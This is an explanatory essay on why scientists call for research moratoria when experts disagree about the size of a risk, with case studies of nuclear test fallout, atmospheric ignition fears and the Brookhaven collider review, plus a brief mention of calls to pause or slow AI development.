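# Why scientists call for research moratoria when they disagree about the size of a risk

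## What a research moratorium is and when scientists ask for one

A research moratorium, or research pause, is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research. Researchers sometimes adopt one voluntarily, and sometimes a government or funder imposes it, but whoever starts it expects it to end on some date or once some condition is met. Since the 1950s, scientists have asked for moratoria on nuclear weapons tests, gene splicing, experiments that make influenza viruses more contagious, and the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

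Scientists have usually made these requests when experts agreed that the work might do serious harm but disagreed about how likely the harm was. Their estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The case for a pause is that nobody knows the size of the risk well, better evidence may be within reach, and the harm might be impossible to undo. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little to gain from waiting, and someone who is sure of disaster should want a permanent ban. Opponents answer that a pause gives up useful knowledge now in exchange for evidence that may never arrive.

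### Moratorium, ban, funding pause and slowdown

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant an imperial edict that let a debtor pay late. The legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, place a moratorium between consent and prohibition, since the activity may afterwards resume freely, resume under rules, or become illegal. Its organizers must decide which activities it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and whether it ends on a set date, after an outside event, or through a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting.

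A ban has no end condition, although legislators can always repeal it. People blur the distinction between a ban and a moratorium, sometimes on purpose. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan remarks that "moratorium" can mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His main example is federal support for research on human fetuses and embryos. In 1974 Congress suspended most such work until an expert commission reported, which was a true moratorium, and the health department then wrote rules that let much of the research continue. But the rules required an ethics board to approve riskier projects, and in 1980 the board lost its budget. The department could then approve none of those projects, so they were effectively banned, even though the moratorium had formally ended and nobody had openly chosen a ban.

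That history also shows the limits of a funding pause, in which a funder withholds money from a line of research without forbidding it. Work on in vitro fertilization continued in private American clinics, funded by patients' fees and donations. Cook-Deegan cites a congressional research office that concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of steering the work when it withdrew its money. President Clinton faced the same limit in 1997, after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. He barred federal money for human cloning and asked all researchers, including those with private money, to hold off voluntarily until the bioethics commission had reported. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, endorsed that request in its *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*.

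Restraint in publishing differs from a moratorium because it limits the spread of a result that somebody already has. A laboratory could do either one alone or both together. Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu* describes how, in January 2012, influenza researchers halted experiments on a bird flu virus adapted to mammals while two manuscripts on how to make it stayed unpublished.

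A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast research advances without stopping it. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) covers a July petition in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help "decelerate" their industry. Calls for oversight are different. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) covers an October call for a body to enforce AI safety standards. Research that met the standards could still go ahead at full speed.

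### Agreeing that a harm is possible, and agreeing on its size

Suppose a laboratory plans to work for a year with an altered virus. One virologist puts the chance that the virus escapes and starts an epidemic at 1 in 10,000. That is a risk estimate, a statement of how probable the harm is.

A colleague declines to estimate the chance of an escape but points out that laboratories have run the same procedure 300 times without one. If the chance were above about 1 in 100 per run, 300 runs without an escape would happen less than one time in twenty, so the colleague can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1 in 100. This is a risk bound, a ceiling on the probability that leaves open whether the true figure is 1 in 200 or 1 in a billion. Listeners easily mistake a bound for an estimate, and then either become alarmed by the ceiling or assume that someone has measured the risk and found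 it small.

The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the epidemic would kill a million people, a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected loss of 100 deaths. A third virologist who puts the probability at 1 in 10 million gets an expected loss of a tenth of a death. All three accept that an escape is possible, but they lack consensus on the size of the risk, meaning broad agreement on roughly how likely and how bad the harm is. An expected loss of 100 deaths is hard to justify for a year of ordinary virology, but a promising vaccine program might justify an expected loss of a tenth of a death.

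More trouble-free runs would narrow the gap, but slowly. By the same reasoning, laboratories would need about 30,000 trouble-free runs to lower the upper limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and if the first virologist is right, doing that many runs is itself dangerous. For rare and severe harms, experts therefore usually rely on theory, analogy with other accidents and judgment, which leave much more room for disagreement.

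Herzog and Parson distinguish three kinds of moratorium. Some are for managing risk, some arise in conflicts of principle, where opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences, and some help negotiators strike a bargain. Better data can change minds only when the disagreement is about risk. Barbara Prainsack of the University of Vienna similarly observed in 2019 that moratoria in science policy tend to appear where people don't object in principle to a technology but want more time to work out when it would be safe or whether to prohibit some uses of it.

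### From a new result to a request to stop

According to Herzog and Parson, people propose a risk-management moratorium when they think that a harm could be severe and perhaps irreversible, that it is poorly understood, and that existing controls are inadequate, and when continuing the work would make the danger worse or harder to assess, usually because the activity is growing fast.

These episodes tend to follow a similar order. A new result or capability appears, and someone describes a way it could do serious harm. Direct data are scarce because the work has rarely or never been done, so experts rely on different evidence and their estimates diverge. Some scientists ask for a halt while the question goes to a meeting or formal review. Then the work resumes, with or without new rules, or the parties reach a stalemate.

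Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit, went through much of this sequence. The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?* recounts that in 2015, shortly before a journal published the first attempt to edit human embryos, one group of scientists called for a moratorium in *Nature* and another called for a prudent path forward in *Science*. An international summit that year concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" certain conditions were met. In late 2018, a researcher in China announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited. In March 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists asked for a global moratorium on clinical uses until an international framework set the terms for permitting them. They stressed that they did not want a permanent ban, as BioCentury's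 *Researchers call for global moratorium, not outright ban, on germline editing* (2019) noted.

The response to that proposal shows how much the end condition matters. A leader of the World Health Organization's expert committee on genome editing told reporters that a "vague moratorium" was not the answer. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* objects that the proposal was quite specific, and that the remark contributed to a misunderstanding that the pause would have no defined length.

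A moratorium may not end even when it has a clear end condition. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider after its scientists had reported on sustainable catches. In 1990 the scientists concluded that some stocks could support limited hunting. Member states kept the moratorium anyway, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Scientists also repeatedly assessed the risk of dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea without reaching a clear conclusion, and political pressure eventually turned a moratorium on the practice into a ban. In both disputes some participants objected to the activity itself, which is probably why the scientific reviews settled so little.

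The six disputes below are mainly about risk, and their outcomes range from no pause to a pause that ended in agreed rules.

| Case | Year | Who asked for a stop | What was in dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | 1942–45 | No public request; project physicists raised the danger among themselves | Whether a nuclear explosion could set the air burning | Secret calculations; the first test went ahead |
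| Nuclear test fallout | 1957–58 | Linus Pauling and thousands of other scientists | How much disease small radiation doses cause | Testing pause from 1958 to 1961; partial test ban treaty in 1963 |
| Recombinant DNA (gene splicing) | 1974 | A committee of biologists under Paul Berg | Whether altered organisms could escape and cause disease | Voluntary pause, then safety rules |
| Particle colliders | 1999–2008 | A few critics, some through lawsuits | Whether collisions could destroy the Earth | Safety reviews; no pause |
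| Influenza research | 2012 and 2014 | Influenza researchers, then outside scientists | The chance of an escape or misuse of a more contagious virus | Voluntary pause, then a US funding pause; dispute unresolved |
| AI | 2023 | Signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | The chance of catastrophe from more capable systems | No pause; later calls for a slowdown |

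### How common such calls are

Herzog and Parson call moratorium proposals "a frequent response" to controversial technology. There is some support for this in climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate to offset warming. By 2016 they had found eighteen proposals for a moratorium in that field. The proposals came from scientists, lawyers, environmental groups and former officials, including both supporters and opponents of research.

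There appears to be no census of research moratoria or of technological restraint in general. Herzog and Parson found the scholarly literature "strikingly thin" because most earlier studies described a single case and none drew on more than two. Their own collection of twelve cases is not meant to be a full count. They left out moratoria that people proposed but never put into effect, and kept only recent cases that had attracted significant debate and a good secondary literature. Seven of the twelve come from diplomacy. The other five concern biology, and only the pauses on recombinant DNA and on virus research fit cleanly into the risk-management type.

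A stricter definition leaves even fewer. In *On Asilomars*, an April 2015 blog post for Stanford Law School, the law professor Hank Greely looked for cases in which scientists called for a moratorium on their own research until they could meet to discuss the issues. (Asilomar is the Californian conference center where biologists discussed recombinant DNA in 1975.) He found at least two, which he thought were too few to judge whether the method works. The 2014 funding pause on influenza research did not fully qualify, because the government had imposed it. Human reproductive cloning did not qualify either, because although scientists almost universally denounced it, he could not recall them formally calling for a moratorium. He listed sending messages to alien civilizations as a possible future case, after 28 people in the field urged that nobody transmit without worldwide consensus.

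Moratoria and calls for them are also hard to count because people disagree about which cases qualify. Greely described the 2015 article in *Science* on genome editing as a call for a moratorium, while the Hastings Center essay contrasts it with one. From 1999, several European governments blocked new approvals of genetically modified crops for years. Most observers regard this as a moratorium, but the European Union's official position is that there never was one.

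Cook-Deegan wrote that biomedical researchers who think of moratoria are apt to think first of recombinant DNA. The example is also used outside biology. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, presents the geneticists' restraint as a possible guide for the leaders of AI companies. Other moratoria get much less attention. In July 2021, five French public research institutions announced a three-month suspension of work on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, after a second laboratory worker fell ill with the disease. The laboratories where both patients had worked restarted only in September 2022.

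Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember the dangerous weapons states built and overlook those they gave up, so a survey of the record will undercount cases of restraint. He notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers similar ground in its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, but it had investigated only three cases in depth and describes the rest as plausible and incomplete. Both collections also include projects that ended over cost, politics or public taste, so they are weak evidence of how often scientists ask their colleagues to stop.

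The larger gap is that nobody has listed the disputed risks that led to no request for a pause, or to a request that everyone ignored. The collider and ignition cases are in the table only because the feared harm was so spectacular. Critics of moratoria have the same problem. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, argue that policymakers have "frequently overreacted" to new biology with hasty bans and pauses, but a list of overreactions cannot show how often policymakers reacted sensibly or did nothing.

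Calls for research moratoria are common in the sense that they recur across fields and decades. But probably only a small share of disputed risks prompt such a call, since laboratories deal with most hazards through ordinary safety rules. The fraction of famous pauses that went well is also not a reliable estimate of the odds that the next one will.

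## How the same data gave opposite verdicts: nuclear test fallout

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952. Hydrogen bombs threw radioactive debris into the stratosphere, which settled over the whole globe as fallout for up to two years afterward. Scientists worried most about strontium-90. It is chemically similar to calcium, so it passes through crops and milk into human bones, where it irradiates the marrow that makes blood cells and can cause leukemia.

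In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), said that the added radiation from fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". The AEC tested the country's bombs and was also responsible for protecting the public from them. Three years later the chemist Linus Pauling told a group of colleagues that a single British test would cause about 1,000 deaths from leukemia. Neither man had direct evidence about doses as small as those from fallout, so both had to extrapolate from the effects of much larger doses. They reached different verdicts because the evidence fitted two ways of doing this.

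### The evidence and where it ran out

Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who normally worked on fruit flies, collected what doctors knew about people who had received a lot of radiation. Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, describes the four groups he used: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, adults who had received X-ray treatment for a disease of the spine, infants who had received it for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. Leukemia was unusually common in all four, and the excess seemed to rise in proportion to the dose. In May 1957 Lewis published his estimate in *Science*: each rad of radiation adds about 2 cases of leukemia per million people per year. (The rad measures absorbed radiation. For fallout, the rem and the roentgen are nearly the same size, so figures in the three units can be compared directly.)

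Lewis had only one small set of data for doses below 100 rem. He estimated that fallout exposed the average American to 0.001 roentgen a year, or 0.07 roentgen over a 70-year life, less than a thousandth of the doses for which he had good evidence. Researchers could not measure the risk at such low doses by counting cases, because a leukemia caused by fallout looks like any other, and a few extra cases would be too few to detect among the thousands that occur anyway.

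### Two lines through the same points

Geneticists tended to assume that risk falls in a straight line with dose, down to zero, and on this linear model every dose carries some risk. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and later experiments found the same pattern down to 25 roentgens. If leukemia can start with a mutation in one blood-forming cell, then halving the dose halves the number of damaged cells, but each damaged cell is still just as likely to cause the disease.

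Many physicians and the AEC assumed that radiation has a threshold dose below which it does no harm. Many poisons work this way because the body can clear small amounts or repair the damage they do. Pauling gave the example of sleeping pills, which do little harm at one a night but can kill if someone takes a month's supply at once. Leukemia specialists who believed in a threshold for radiation put it at around 50 roentgens.

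The table compares Lewis's straight line with a made-up threshold model. In the threshold model, the risk begins at 50 rads and then rises slightly faster than Lewis's line, so that both models give the same risk at 400 rads.

| Dose | Extra leukemias per million people per year, straight line | Same, threshold at 50 rads |
|---|---|---|
| 400 rads | 800 | 800 |
| 200 rads | 400 | 343 |
| 100 rads | 200 | 114 |
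| 0.1 rad | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose doctors follow 5,000 people for five years after a dose of 200 rads. The straight-line model predicts 10 extra leukemias, and the threshold model predicts between 8 and 9. Chance could easily move the count by three, so the doctors could not tell which model was right. Yet at 0.1 rad, the straight-line model predicts some deaths and the threshold model predicts none.

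Critics questioned Lewis's low-dose evidence. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that the data could not support any conclusion about the shape of the curve at low doses, and that anyone who used them to prove a threshold would face the same criticism. Austin Brues of Argonne National Laboratory noted that some of the bomb survivors whose dose Lewis had put at about 50 rem had suffered acute radiation symptoms, so they had probably received at least 100. That left Lewis with even less low-dose evidence than he thought. Lewis had told Congress only that a straight line was the "prudent course" in the absence of other information. George Beadle, who chaired Caltech's biology division, said in 1957 that the human data were consistent with both a straight line and a threshold, which seems the fairest reading.

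### From a tiny risk to a death toll

Suppose everyone on Earth received a single extra dose of 0.1 rad. On Lewis's line, each person's risk of leukemia would rise by 0.2 in a million per year, or 12 in a million over the next 60 years. The ordinary lifetime risk at the time was roughly 4,900 in a million, so it would rise to about 4,912, an increase few people would worry about. But across the world's population, then about 2.5 billion, it would mean 30,000 deaths. If there is a threshold at 50 rads, the same dose would cause no deaths.

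Pauling's figure of 1,000 deaths came from a calculation of this kind, which is set out in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science. From a draft of Lewis's paper he took the estimate that 0.002 roentgen a year from strontium-90 gives a person a 5 in a million risk of leukemia. He assumed that bombs with 50 megatons of fission would deliver that dose to everyone if their fallout spread evenly. In a population of 2.5 billion, that risk means 12,500 deaths. The British test was to be about a tenth as large, which gives 1,250 deaths, close to the 1,000 Pauling spoke of.

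Lewis privately thought this careless, because fallout does not spread evenly. Most of it lands in the northern hemisphere. On the linear model, however, uneven fallout lowers the total harm only if it lands mostly where few people live, and most people live in the north. The United Nations working paper *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958) put the average fallout where people live at about twice the global average.

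Lewis's own figures were much smaller, mainly because they covered only the United States. At congressional hearings in June 1957, he estimated that fallout at the current rate would eventually cause about 10 leukemia deaths a year among 172 million Americans, and that it was already causing 1 to 3. He called this "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population but added that "it does correspond to somebody".

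In his 1958 book *No More War!*, Pauling estimated that each year of testing would cause 8,000 leukemia deaths worldwide. Assuming no threshold, the United Nations paper gave between 365 and 4,920 cases per year of testing, depending on the pace of the tests and on whether people ate mainly milk or rice. Its compilers warned that these were numbers existing knowledge could not rule out, not likely results. Estimates from the straight line differed by a factor of about twenty, but the choice between a line and a threshold mattered more.

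The US government eventually published both answers as a single range. *Health Implications of Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing through 1961* (Federal Radiation Council, 1962) estimated that all tests to that date would cause between zero and 2,000 leukemias in the United States over 70 years. For the upper figure, the Council assumed that natural radiation, about 7,000 millirem in a lifetime, caused a tenth of American leukemias, or 84,000 in 70 years. Fallout would give the average person's marrow 175 millirem, one-fortieth as much, and so cause about 2,000. The lower figure was zero because there might be a threshold dose below which radiation causes no leukemia.

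There was less disagreement about inherited damage. Even the Federal Radiation Council thought it "virtually certain" that the lowest doses cause some mutations, but estimates of the harm differed widely. Pauling said in 1958 that continued testing would harm 15,000 children a year, and by 1962 he estimated that past tests would eventually cause gross defects in about one million children. The Council's best estimates for the United States, scaled to the world with its own multipliers, come to about 50,000 over all future generations. Newer experiments on mice probably explain part of the gap, because they found that radiation delivered slowly caused only a sixth as many mutations as the same dose delivered quickly. The Council also counted only severe defects and said that infant and embryonic deaths might be more numerous.

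### Disagreement over values presented as disagreement over facts

The Federal Radiation Council observed that many apparent differences among scientists came from how they presented their numbers. In the example above, "1 in 83,000" and "30,000 deaths" are the same estimate. Defenders of testing usually quoted the risk to one person, and opponents usually quoted the total number of deaths.

Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, preferred to compare fallout with everyday life. In April 1957 he answered a radio appeal by Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel peace laureate, by saying that living in some brick houses adds far more radiation than fallout does. He thought people should worry only about effects large enough to detect. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, he also claimed that fallout could increase 15,000-fold without hazard.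 Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, wrote with his colleague Albert Latter that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being one ounce overweight.

Most of these comparisons are compatible with Pauling's totals. A risk smaller than that from an extra ounce of fat can still kill thousands of people when billions share it. In *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*, Pauling complained that Teller was giving an opinion when he called the effects of fallout insignificant, and that Teller never told readers how many children would be affected so that they could judge for themselves. Teller had also written that nobody had observed an effect of fallout on the mutation rate. Pauling replied that medical records were too poor to reveal even a ten percent increase.

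Pauling also presented a disputed claim as fact when he wrote in his 1957 appeal that every added amount of radiation damages health. He told President Eisenhower that experts were in "essentially unanimous agreement" about the general magnitude of the effects. That same week, experts at the congressional hearings were arguing about whether low doses cause leukemia at all. In its summary, the committee called the threshold "the great unknown" in the field.

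The disagreement about fallout reflected a dispute about nuclear weapons. Libby contrasted the "small controlled risk" of testing with the "terrible risk" of abandoning the defense effort. The philosopher Sidney Hook called the effects of fallout part of "the tragic costs of freedom". Schweitzer objected that testing was harming the whole world's health for the security of a few nations, and that most people had neither consented to this nor stood to gain from it. Beadle noticed that scientists' views of the hazard tended to follow their views of the bomb. Those who thought a larger arsenal prevented war tended to dismiss the biological risk, while those who thought it made war more likely were tempted to support their position with arguments that only sounded scientific.

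Some of the geneticists kept the two questions separate. Alfred Sturtevant of Caltech thought a threshold for mutations extremely unlikely, but he said the gains from testing might still be worth the risk. Lewis declined to sign an advertisement against testing that relied on work like his. Someone could even accept all of Pauling's figures and side with Teller. If ending tests added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives, more than Pauling's estimate of yearly leukemia deaths. Pauling thought ending tests would make war less likely, because continued testing would help more countries acquire the bomb. This disagreement was also partly factual, but no study of radiation could have settled it.

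Pauling and Teller debated on a San Francisco television station on February 20, 1958. Pauling gave his figure of 15,000 children a year. Teller answered that nobody had proved the alleged damage with decent statistics, that there might be none, and that very small doses might even be helpful. Then he turned to the Soviet Union and said freedom mattered more to him than peace. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate* judges that Teller did better on camera and that by the end science had only "a supporting role".

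Some of the experts also disagreed about which mistake would be worse. At the 1957 hearings Ernest Pollard, a Yale biophysicist, argued that assuming a straight line would do little harm if a threshold later turned up, but that if policy relied on a threshold that did not exist, "we are in trouble". Shields Warren, a pathologist who had run the AEC's biology division, thought that policy should follow the most probable case, which he believed was a threshold. Pollard's argument is stronger if caution does little harm. Warren and Libby thought caution would do serious harm by weakening the deterrent.

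### The appeal, the moratorium and the treaty

On May 15, 1957, the day of the British test, Pauling began collecting signatures on an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 2,000 American scientists signed within about two weeks, and he released the appeal on June 3. The National Library of Medicine records that Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". Clippings in Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013* show that newspapers soon ran headlines about Pauling's supposed communist ties.

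In January 1958 Pauling took a worldwide version of the petition to the United Nations with 9,235 signatures, a total that later grew to 11,021 from 49 countries. About a third of the signers were biologists and 17 percent were physicists. The signatures did not show a consensus on the size of the risk, and Caron cites a historian who found that most leading American scientists had not signed. Beadle objected that scientists who took a political position should make clear that they were giving private opinions. Time's *He Believes*, a hostile profile from 1960, pointed out that the petition did not mention inspections, which were the main obstacle in the negotiations. That year a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of those who had helped circulate the petition, and Pauling refused.

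The governments kept testing after the scientists asked them to stop, and tests worldwide rose from 55 in 1957 to nearly 120 in 1958. Five weeks after the television debate, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to suspend testing. The timing suited him, since the Soviet Union had just finished a long series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. Some of Eisenhower's scientific advisers urged him to accept, but he sided with the Pentagon and the AEC and went ahead with the American tests. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most violations of a ban. Eisenhower then proposed a one-year suspension alongside talks on a treaty, and from November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing.

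The moratorium lasted almost three years. Engineering & Science reports that strontium-90 in American milk fell rapidly and that public alarm subsided. But the test-ban talks stalled over inspections, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. The United States followed two weeks later, at first underground, and in 1962 both countries tested more than in any other year. On August 5, 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

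The scientists' campaign probably mattered most by making atmospheric tests unpopular. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the largest American protest group, made fallout its central argument and drew on calculations like Lewis's. The National Library of Medicine attributes the treaty to growing pressure in both countries. The treaty's terms fit this explanation, because they ended the tests that spread fallout but let weapons development continue. A diplomatic explanation fits equally well, because the negotiators had failed to agree on how to police underground tests. Arms Control Wonk adds that Khrushchev was ready to sign once Soviet scientists had shown they could improve their weapons through underground tests.

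On balance, the campaign made a halt to testing more attractive to governments, but diplomacy and military convenience seem to have decided when the halt began, when it collapsed and what replaced it. The 1958 moratorium depended on progress toward a treaty, not on finding out whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation did no harm. New evidence did not end that dispute, and in 1962 the Federal Radiation Council still could not say whether a threshold existed. Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, where they released much less fallout, so the answer mattered much less. France and China did not sign the treaty, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

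### What later evidence shows about low doses

Both sides had overlooked the danger of radioactive iodine from fallout, which reaches children through fresh milk. In 1959 Lewis showed that it was giving the thyroid glands of American infants about 18 times the dose that adults received. Researchers had paid it little attention because half of it decays every eight days, and average doses for the whole population had hidden the greater danger to infants.

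The dispute about the shape of the curve has narrowed since then. A United Nations radiation committee's *Report to the General Assembly* distinguishes two kinds of damage. Radiation that kills many cells can harm an organ, but only above a threshold. Radiation that alters a cell without killing it may eventually lead to cancer if the cell repairs itself imperfectly. The physicians of the 1950s were therefore right about radiation sickness, and Lewis's mechanism for leukemia has held up well. By the mid-1990s, American and United Nations committees had found roughly straight-line relationships for several other cancers.

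The effects of the lowest doses are still uncertain. Los Alamos Science's *Radiation and Risk* (1995) found no convincing evidence that natural background radiation is harmful, and noted that human cells sometimes adapt to small doses in the laboratory. More recent evidence tends to support Lewis. The INWORKS study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States reported in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers who had accumulated less than 10 rads. But 10 rads is more than fifty times the average American marrow dose from all tests through 1961.

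The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, uses a straight line without a threshold to set safety limits. It regards the line as a prudent assumption for planning, much as Lewis did. In 2012 the United Nations committee advised against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to predict the number of cases, because the risk at such doses is too uncertain. By that standard, Pauling should not have presented 1,000 deaths as a forecast, and Strauss had no basis for telling the public that there would be none.

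## When a very low estimate is not trusted: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

Radiation experts disagreed with one another about fallout. But when physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire, and later whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, nearly all the specialists agreed that the risk was tiny or zero. It was harder to decide how far to trust that answer when a mistake might end all life on the planet.

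### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, realized that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released by this fusion heated the neighboring air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

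The best-known account of the physics is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which hot air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy when its electrons give off radiation. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes the heated region. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

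Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming, for example, that two nuclei would react whenever they collided squarely. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature. At the highest temperatures they considered, it would lose energy less than three times as fast. But a fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fuel completely to heat a large enough ball of air that much, and the first bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium.

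"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air. It also acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

None of this amounts to a probability, but Compton reportedly gave one in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, he said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) could find no basis for the figure. The 1946 report contains no risk estimate and no results from which anyone could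 derive one. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it.

In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe about the puzzle. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He replied through a colleague that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so the analysis supported no meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Still, the figure suggests how much risk Compton was willing to accept. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

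The project never paused over the question. The work was secret, so no outsider could ask for a halt, and when the physicists first took up the problem, they feared Germany would build a bomb before them. They could also do the calculation while the engineering went on. Some doubt remained, though. At the first test, in July 1945, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In October, Teller wrote that the risk had been greater for the July test than it would be for a future hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for the test.

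Later work supports their conclusion. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, as the real oceans contain.

### Strange matter at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, the year before it started up, a letter in *Scientific American* and a story in the London *Sunday Times* raised the possibility that it could destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, revised 2000), considered black holes, a collapse of the vacuum, and strange matter.

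The reviewers dismissed black holes because gravity would be far too weak in RHIC's collisions to form one. They also considered a collapse of the vacuum, in which empty space would drop into a lower-energy state and the change would spread outward at the speed of light. They estimated this risk from collisions between cosmic rays, the fast particles that cross space. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and none had set off a collapse. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the reviewers put the chance that it would set one off below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

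Strange matter was harder to rule out. Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third type, the strange quark, and physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable too.
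3. RHIC's collisions can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. Such a strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down and bring it to rest in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with atomic nuclei to form larger negative strangelets, in a runaway reaction that consumes the planet.

Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so a negative strangelet would attract them. A positive one would repel them and sit harmlessly in the material like an unusual nucleus.

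Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt that strange matter is stable, that negative strangelets exist, and that RHIC could make them. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while RHIC's collisions are extremely hot, so the collisions were unlikely to produce one. One model of how particles clump together put the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. But physicists could not yet use the theory of quarks to predict the properties of strange matter reliably, so the reviewers also looked for evidence in nature.

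Physicists used the Moon as evidence about the risk from particle colliders. It has no atmosphere to protect it, so heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking the iron in its surface for about 5 billion years. If those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, it would have turned the Moon into strange matter.

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set an upper bound on the risk. They estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there, then cut this by a factor of a million because strangelets made on the Moon would usually be moving fast and would break up before they stopped. That left 10²² collisions that could have destroyed the Moon but did not, so the chance of disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a total risk of at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

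The result depended on which lunar collisions were considered a fair substitute for collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC. In the table, "gold" includes all the heaviest nuclei, and "lower energy" is the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper limit on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
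| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no useful limit) |

The reviewers favored the first row because they thought that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to be a good substitute for gold. Using only the collisions most like RHIC's would give no limit.

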